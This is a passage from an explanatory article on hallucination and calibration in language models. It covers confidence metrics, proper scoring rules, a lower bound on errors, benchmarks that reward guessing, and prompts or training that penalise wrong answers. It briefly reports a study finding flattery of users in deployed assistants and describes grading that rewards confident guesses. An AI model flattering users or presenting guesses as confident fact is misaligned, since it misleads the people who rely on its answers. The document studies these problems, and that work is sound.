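# Hallucination in large language models and external sources of calibrated confidence

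## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a great deal of text and writes answers by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Some of its answers are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. They often read exactly like true answers, and the confidence a model states when asked is often a poor guide to whether it is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers studying hallucination often measure how far models fall short of this, and some look outside the model for a better warning that an answer may be false.

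*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an example of a confident wrong answer. Asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a leading model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The recipient was Michio Sugeno, but Hinton is a believable answer because he is a famous researcher on neural networks. This one error doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in 7% of the answers it gives with 93% confidence. Measuring calibration requires many answers, each with a stated confidence and a record of whether it was right. Improving the model's confidence estimates may require information from outside the model.

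### False answers and confident false answers

Here, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Their plausibility makes them harmful because people can believe them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases that they believed were correct. Other work uses the term more loosely, and some experiments count every answer that differs from the reference answer as a hallucination.

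Giving a false answer with high confidence is a different failure from just giving a false answer. If the model had given Hinton 30% confidence, the answer would still have been wrong, but the reader would have had a reason to check it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors into four types, by whether the model can produce the right answer at all and whether its certainty is high or low. They first ask the model a quiz question directly. If it repeatedly answers correctly, they ask again in other prompts with the same meaning and check for errors.

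A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), these confident errors made up 9% to 43% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer. The range is wide and the models are small, but even the lower figure means that filtering out low-confidence answers would miss some errors that more knowledge would not have prevented.

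### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it assigns to words, the number it states, or the agreement among its repeated answers.

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If a name has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36. Long answers get small products whether or not they are correct, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. The method suits multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer, better than free text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and that it is unclear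 how to turn the token probabilities of any one wording into confidence that the answer is Paris.

Stated confidence is the form of confidence that a user sees, and it can be obtained without access to the model's internals. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a typical prompt, asking for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that stated confidence mixes two questions: whether anything inside the model tracks its uncertainty, and whether its words express that uncertainty accurately.

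A model's stated confidence can also depend only weakly on whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang asked models to rate their confidence in correct answers and in plausible wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. On average, the correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the wrong one. The two got the same rating in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher rating in 22%.

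To measure agreement, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. The largest group's share of the answers is the confidence. If seven of ten answers amount to Paris, two to Rome and one to Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such guessing to training and tests that reward it. The disagreement was a warning that a single answer would not have provided. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and describes earlier work that compares different models because they often make different mistakes.

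These readings can disagree about the same answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text that preceded it when they measured its token probability. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. The main tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in four larger ones, and the study included no closed commercial model. Even so, a claim that a model is well calibrated is hard to interpret unless the reading and the prompt are specified.

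### Ten answers, three measures

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it, a predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. Take an invented set of ten answers, six of them right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.30 |
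| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.10 |

The model behind them is overconfident at every level. **Expected calibration error (ECE)** averages the gaps and weights each by the number of answers in its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and conf_b is the group's average confidence. For the ten answers, the error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. On real data confidence takes many values, so researchers sort answers into bins, usually ten of equal width, and the result depends somewhat on the bins. Kim and Kang found that this mattered little in their own comparison. Other ways of estimating the error changed the gap between token and stated confidence by at most 0.027, while changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

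The **Brier score** drops the groups and looks at each answer by itself. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 2.72, so the average, which is the score, is 0.272. Nearly half of the total comes from the two wrong answers at 80%.

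Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. It is usually measured by the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains this as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the lower in 5, and the same in 8, the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625.

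Suppose now that the model gives the same ten answers but states 60% for each. Six in ten are right, so the ECE falls to zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the number gives no help at all in deciding which answers to check. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same defect in classifiers, where a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequencies can reach a perfect ECE. A third set of numbers, 75% for the first group and 50% for the other six answers, is just as well calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.625, the same as for the original confidences:

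| Confidence stated for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.272 | 0.625 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 75%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

Both corrected sets rely on hindsight, which a model answering new questions lacks, but they show why ECE should not be used alone. The last row has the best Brier score because that measure rewards both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. Always stating the overall frequency of correct answers would score 0.240 here, which serves as a baseline. The Brier skill score, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) applies to forecasts, is one minus the ratio of the actual score to this baseline. For the original confidences it is 1 − 0.272 / 0.240, or about −0.13, so they did worse than stating the overall frequency every time.

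None of these measures can be inferred from accuracy alone. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were less well calibrated. Developers nonetheless report accuracy far more often than calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

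### An upper limit on ECE under overconfidence

If a model is overconfident in every bin, each gap is simply confidence minus accuracy, and the weighted sum collapses:

ECE = average confidence − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

The inequality holds because confidence cannot exceed 1. In the ten answers, average confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is the 0.20 found above, below the limit of 0.40. Readers can use the limit to check published tables quickly. If a reported ECE exceeds it, either the model was underconfident somewhere, the accuracy and the ECE were computed on different sets of answers, or one of the two figures is wrong.

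If a model is overconfident throughout, its expected calibration error (ECE) can't exceed its error rate. In Chhikara's results, GPT-4o answered 35.14% of SimpleQA's hard factual questions correctly in free text, with an ECE of 0.450. That is below the limit of 0.649, so GPT-4o could have been overconfident throughout, in which case its average confidence was about 80%. On the easier TriviaQA questions, with one right and three wrong options to choose from, it got 95.55% right with an ECE of 0.083. That is above the limit of 0.0445, so it can't have been overconfident throughout. GPT-4-turbo also exceeded its limit on TriviaQA, but barely, with 0.048 against 0.0457.

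Chhikara suggests that inflated confidence likely caused the rise in ECE that both models showed when given answer options. Inflated confidence cannot fully explain the result for GPT-4o. Overconfident bins can contribute no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, 0.0445, so at least 0.0385 of GPT-4o's ECE of 0.083 must come from bins where the model was underconfident. This assumes that the share of wrong answers and the ECE are both correct, which the table alone cannot establish.

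### Scores that reward an honest report

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who knows the scoring formula has no incentive to misreport their confidence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The paper treats higher scores as better. For the Brier score, lower is better, so the best report minimises the expected score.

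The proof for the Brier score is short. Let q be the true probability that an answer is right, and p the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability q the answer is right and the cost is (1 − p)²; otherwise the cost is p². The expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability p. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting q honestly is the only way to minimize the average penalty. When q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

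The square is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, its expected value would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a straight line in p, and for any q above one half it slopes down all the way to p = 1. With q = 0.7, the honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30, so anyone trying to minimize the penalty would overstate their confidence. ECE is not proper either, since the constant 60% in the example scored perfectly while discarding information.

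Proper scores began as a way to get honest probabilities from people. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s treated them as rewards for human experts, and credits Brier with recognising the importance of propriety in 1950. But a reward can encourage honesty only if it reaches whoever gives the probability. Computing a Brier score afterwards does not change a language model. The score can affect the model's answers only if it is used in training, or if it is described in the prompt and the model responds to it.

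### What makes a signal external

Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers all come from the model whose answer is in doubt. A signal is external if it comes from documents, penalties, outcomes or other parties. The boundary is less clear in practice, because the model often reads the outside material and then states a new confidence level, which needs the same checks as the model's other confidence estimates. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even irrelevant retrieved passages can raise the model's stated confidence.

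The proposals draw on different external sources. A developer or user can penalize wrong answers, in the prompt or in training, so that "I don't know" becomes the better choice when confidence is low. A search engine can supply the pages that match a claim, or just a count of them. Other models can bet play money on whether an answer is right. A prediction exchange, where people trade contracts on future events, supplies questions whose outcomes had not yet happened when the model was trained. The contract prices also supply a probability that other people have backed with money. Liability and insurance attach a real loss to a false answer and give an insurer a reason to estimate how often false answers will occur.

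## Why models give confident false answers

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Learning to predict text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant by rewarding better answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text leads to false answers even if the training text contains no errors, and that post-training fails to remove all of them because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. The first claim is a theorem, while the second relies on a very short proof and a survey of benchmarks and leaves more room for doubt.

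### Writing statements and judging them

The theorem compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and assume that all the training text is valid. They want to bound err, the probability that a base model writes an error.

They then set up an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without new training because it already assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the model accepts a text when its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Its share of mistakes on the test is err_iiv. The bound is

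err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

The proof handles accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When δ is small, the model and the training distribution give the rejected texts about the same total probability. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since it gives each of them no more than 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

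If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model that has learned nothing about the person gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, because 364 of the dates are wrong. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. Since no date passes the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 rounds to the same figure. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, and a model that has learned them can tell valid spellings from invalid ones, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound doesn't imply any errors.

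The bound is weak when δ is large, but training tends to make δ small. A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to a training text. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, and a sufficiently flexible model should learn to make that change.

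They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It involves only one threshold and concerns the probability of whole texts, not the confidence a model states.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem's minimum number of errors depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method they credit to Alan Turing. If 20 out of 100 statements about birthdays concern people who come up only once, Turing's estimate is that the next such statement has a 20% chance of concerning somebody who hasn't come up at all. A model can only guess that person's birthday, and it will almost always guess wrong.

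In the paper's main example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appear once, since the model may have memorised those birthdays. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates the share the model has never seen.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, has some further terms:

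err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for one million. For ten thousand examples it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The 20% in the example is therefore the value for very large training sets. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about sr + 13/√N, so for large N the bound could not be much higher.

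Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. It is already a valid answer under the theorem, but a base model that matches its training text will give that answer only about as often as it appears there.

Some facts fit this account better than others. Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, acknowledges this case and suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The invented references don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but they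 mean that the share of once-seen facts can't explain all hallucinations. The paper also reports that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination. Using search hit counts as a warning also relies on the link between how often a fact appears and how often models get it right.

Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Training text also contains false statements, which a base model can repeat.

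### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever the base model would guess, but the usual way of grading models gives developers a reason not to do this. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with probability q of being right scores q points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays would score about ten points on average and give about 3,640 false answers, while one that always abstains would score zero and state nothing false. A penalty for wrong answers would make abstaining the better choice when confidence is low.

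Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use. Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests software repairs; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from dozens of fields. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model instead rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with some hallucinations and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so honestly saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer.

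The survey chose its ten benchmarks for their influence rather than at random, and abstention hardly matters in some of them. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. The survey dates from mid-2025, and by 2026 Anthropic had used a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6. Kalai and colleagues describe this score as the number of correct answers minus the number of errors.

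The proof is also narrower than the paper's conclusion. It identifies the best strategy on a test but doesn't show that training leads a model to adopt this strategy. The proposed link is that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training methods. Some evidence shows that rewards matter when they are used directly in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It is harder to establish that public leaderboards have a comparable effect.

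Kalai and colleagues argue that web search doesn't remove the grading problem, because their proof applies to any language model, including one that searches. When a search doesn't settle the question, a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing over abstaining. Some answers also can't be found, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

### Two models on the same questions

OpenAI's own models give an example of how much accuracy can hide. In a post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions on which Chhikara tested GPT-4o. The older model was slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison on all 4,326 questions. They then repeated it after telling the models that only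 correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures:

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 post, GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| 2025 post, o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| 2026 test, GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| 2026 test, o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
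| 2026 test with guessing, GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 2026 test with guessing, o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

When both models guess, their results look almost the same. GPT-5-mini had made far fewer errors mainly because it declined to answer; knowing more facts hardly contributed. It also tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

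Even so, the model that abstains on half of these questions was wrong more often than right when it did answer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI released this model even though most leaderboards would rank a model that guesses higher, so the incentive to guess can't be overwhelming.

### What models can tell about their own answers

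A model can abstain well only if something inside it distinguishes what it has learned from what it has not. Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) provided early evidence that models can make this distinction. According to the review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* by Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), it found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Müller and colleagues add that a model's internal probabilities don't help users unless the model communicates them. *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, perhaps because reasoning gave them a chance to recognise that they didn't have the answer.

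Post-training can weaken this signal. Kalai and colleagues reprint two plots that OpenAI published in 2023, which show GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. This loss of calibration can't have come from the model learning to abstain more often than its training text does, which would be a welcome change, because the only possible answers were A, B, C and D. The plots cover only the token probabilities of one model from 2023, so they don't show how well a current assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

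Newer experiments suggest that models still have usable signals but don't make full use of them. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four commercial models. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The paper reports accuracy and a second score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the share of wrong answers follows by subtraction, to within about a percentage point:

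| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Depending on the model, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the answers the check withheld were wrong, compared with 28% to 49% of all answers given without the check. So disagreement between two of a model's own answers is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. But the check also withheld some right answers, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, and a developer who compares methods by accuracy alone would reject it.

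Even with the check, the four models still answered between 9% and 20% of the questions incorrectly. In most of these cases, the model had presumably judged that two answers with the same mistake agreed. These errors resemble the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found in smaller open models.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

Grading answers as right or wrong explains why a model would guess, but it doesn't fully explain why the guess sounds sure. A test that only checks whether the answer is correct often gives no extra credit for a confident tone, but human raters might. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. If raters favour confident answers that they can't check, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

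The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Müller and colleagues describe studies in which raters preferred answers that agreed with them, and a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found such flattery in five deployed assistants. But agreeing with the user is different from sounding confident. Müller and colleagues also cite a study in which language models helped people verify claims, but people did worse when the model was convincingly wrong. This makes it plausible that raters reward persuasive errors, but it doesn't show that their choices made any model overconfident.

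Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which human feedback reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Feedback could both make false answers rarer and make the remaining ones sound more certain.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Their proof, as summarised by Müller and colleagues, defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the right answers.

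The proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of all models and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's, the answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

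This proves that no model can match every function a mathematician could construct. It doesn't prove that a model must make mistakes about capitals or court cases, because the proof defines the right answers so that they contradict the models. It also counts abstention as an error, since whenever a model answers "I don't know", the right answer is defined as something else. But a model that abstains hasn't presented a falsehood as fact.

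Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model is wrong about infinitely many questions, but their proof contains a mistake. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. This is easy to fix by assigning the questions in a sequence that repeats every model's number infinitely often, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on. The corrected proof would still count abstentions as errors.

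Their argument from the halting problem also applies only to models that must answer every question. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a model answered yes or no to all such questions and was wrong about only finitely many. A programmer could then store the right answers to those exceptions in a table, and the model and the table together would solve the halting problem. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many. A model that may abstain can avoid these errors by answering the cases it can prove and declining the others.

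Kalai and colleagues use a simple example to show that hallucination isn't inevitable. A system that combined a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate if its database were correct. Their lower bound doesn't rule this out, as the example of the missing birthday shows. If the training distribution always gives the person's date of birth but the model always outputs "I don't know", there are two valid answers, and δ is 1 because the model gives all of its probability to a text that has none in the training distribution. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero, so it requires no errors. The theorem limits base models that match their training text, and post-training can move a model away from that text.

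A useful assistant that doesn't hallucinate still isn't easy to build. The database system avoids errors because someone has checked everything it can answer. An assistant that takes open questions has to decide when to abstain, and the agreement check shows how many errors can go undetected. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

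### Whether people would use an assistant that abstains

A more practical objection is that users would leave an assistant that often says "I don't know". GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions in the 2026 test, and someone who needed those answers might well try a competitor. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised it.

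SimpleQA may overstate the problem. Its questions are hard, and some ask for obscure details, such as the years when the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Instead of guessing or refusing, an assistant can also ask what the user means or leave out the doubtful part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example "Sometime in autumn" for a model that isn't sure of the exact date.

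Users who want a guess can still ask for one. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered nearly every question and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. But they acknowledge that users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose a default. Users may also judge that default poorly, since Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on wrong answers that sound confident. An assistant that guesses could therefore seem more helpful until the user discovers its mistakes. Neither version of the Kalai paper tests whether abstaining drives users away, so its commercial cost remains unknown.

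## Penalties for wrong answers, in the prompt and in training

A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident an assistant should be before it answers, a threshold that users rarely specify. Developers can state the penalty in the prompt, subtract it from a model's benchmark score, or build it into the training reward.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. A model with probability q of being right can expect this many points from answering:

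q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when q is greater than t.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions, below which a model should abstain. With t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. Ordinary grading sets t at zero, so wrong answers lose no points and guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

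The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of q. If a model is 80% confident but right 60% of the time, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. The penalty lowers an overconfident model's score, but the model will keep losing points this way unless it learns from the loss.

### Announcing the penalty in a prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model becomes more careful when the prompt states a scoring rule. No points are actually awarded, and the model's parameters don't change. The main prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If an answer has probability q of being right, answering earns 2q − 1 points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when q is above 70%. The prompt also asks for a confidence level and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

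Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway. This second step shows whether the model had held back a right answer or a wrong one. They ran the main comparison on PopQA, a set of factual questions with many about obscure subjects. The first three columns below are shares of all questions, calculated from the reported rates:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong among answers given |
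|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 45.3% | 51.7% | 3.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 55.5% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 47.9% | 22.7% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 30.5% | 65.8% | 3.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 21.7% | 23.0% | 55.3% | 51.5% |

Each model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its share of right answers fell by 8 to 9 percentage points. For every right answer lost, there were about three to five fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least a third as bad as a right answer is good.

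Still, none of the models followed the announced rule exactly. A calibrated model that answers only above 70% confidence would get at most 30% of its answers wrong, and all three models got more than that wrong. Llama 3 8B got more than half wrong. Its stated confidence also remained very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.446 over all questions, compared with 0.104 for GPT-5 mini.

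The size of the penalty hardly mattered. Zong and colleagues tried some extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles, since the first row below matches their results for that version of the prompt. The thresholds and the shares answered are calculated from the reported payoffs and rates:

| Right, wrong, abstain | Best policy | Answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
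| +1, −1, +0.4 | Answer above 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | Answer above 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | Answer above 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

When the penalty was made a hundred times larger, the model answered just as often and was wrong just as often, although it should have stopped answering almost anything it wasn't certain of. Even when the reward for abstaining was 40 times the reward for a right answer, the model answered 43% of the questions. Zong and colleagues also found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor changed little, and they conclude that the model responds to relative payoffs. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table, where the relative payoffs changed greatly. A model whose answers depend little on the size of the penalty would produce both results.

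The announced payoffs as a whole did have some effect, but they account for only part of the improvement. Removing them from the full prompt raised the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 76%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 36% to 43%. Removing the five principles instead raised the share of questions answered to 68%. Without the request for a confidence level, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many answers that would have been right.

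A simpler method does nearly as well as I-CALM on some models. It asks for a confidence level with each answer and shows only the most confident answers. Zong and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of answers shown, using the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. They report that I-CALM improved this measure by 78% for Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini but lowered it by 8% for GPT-5 mini, an average gain of 28.7%. For GPT-5 mini, 32.3% of the shown answers were wrong with the simpler method, against 35.5% with I-CALM.

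### A leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

A benchmark can penalize wrong answers whether or not the penalty changes how the model responds. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining. The index ranges from −100 to 100. Because right and wrong answers carry equal weight, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

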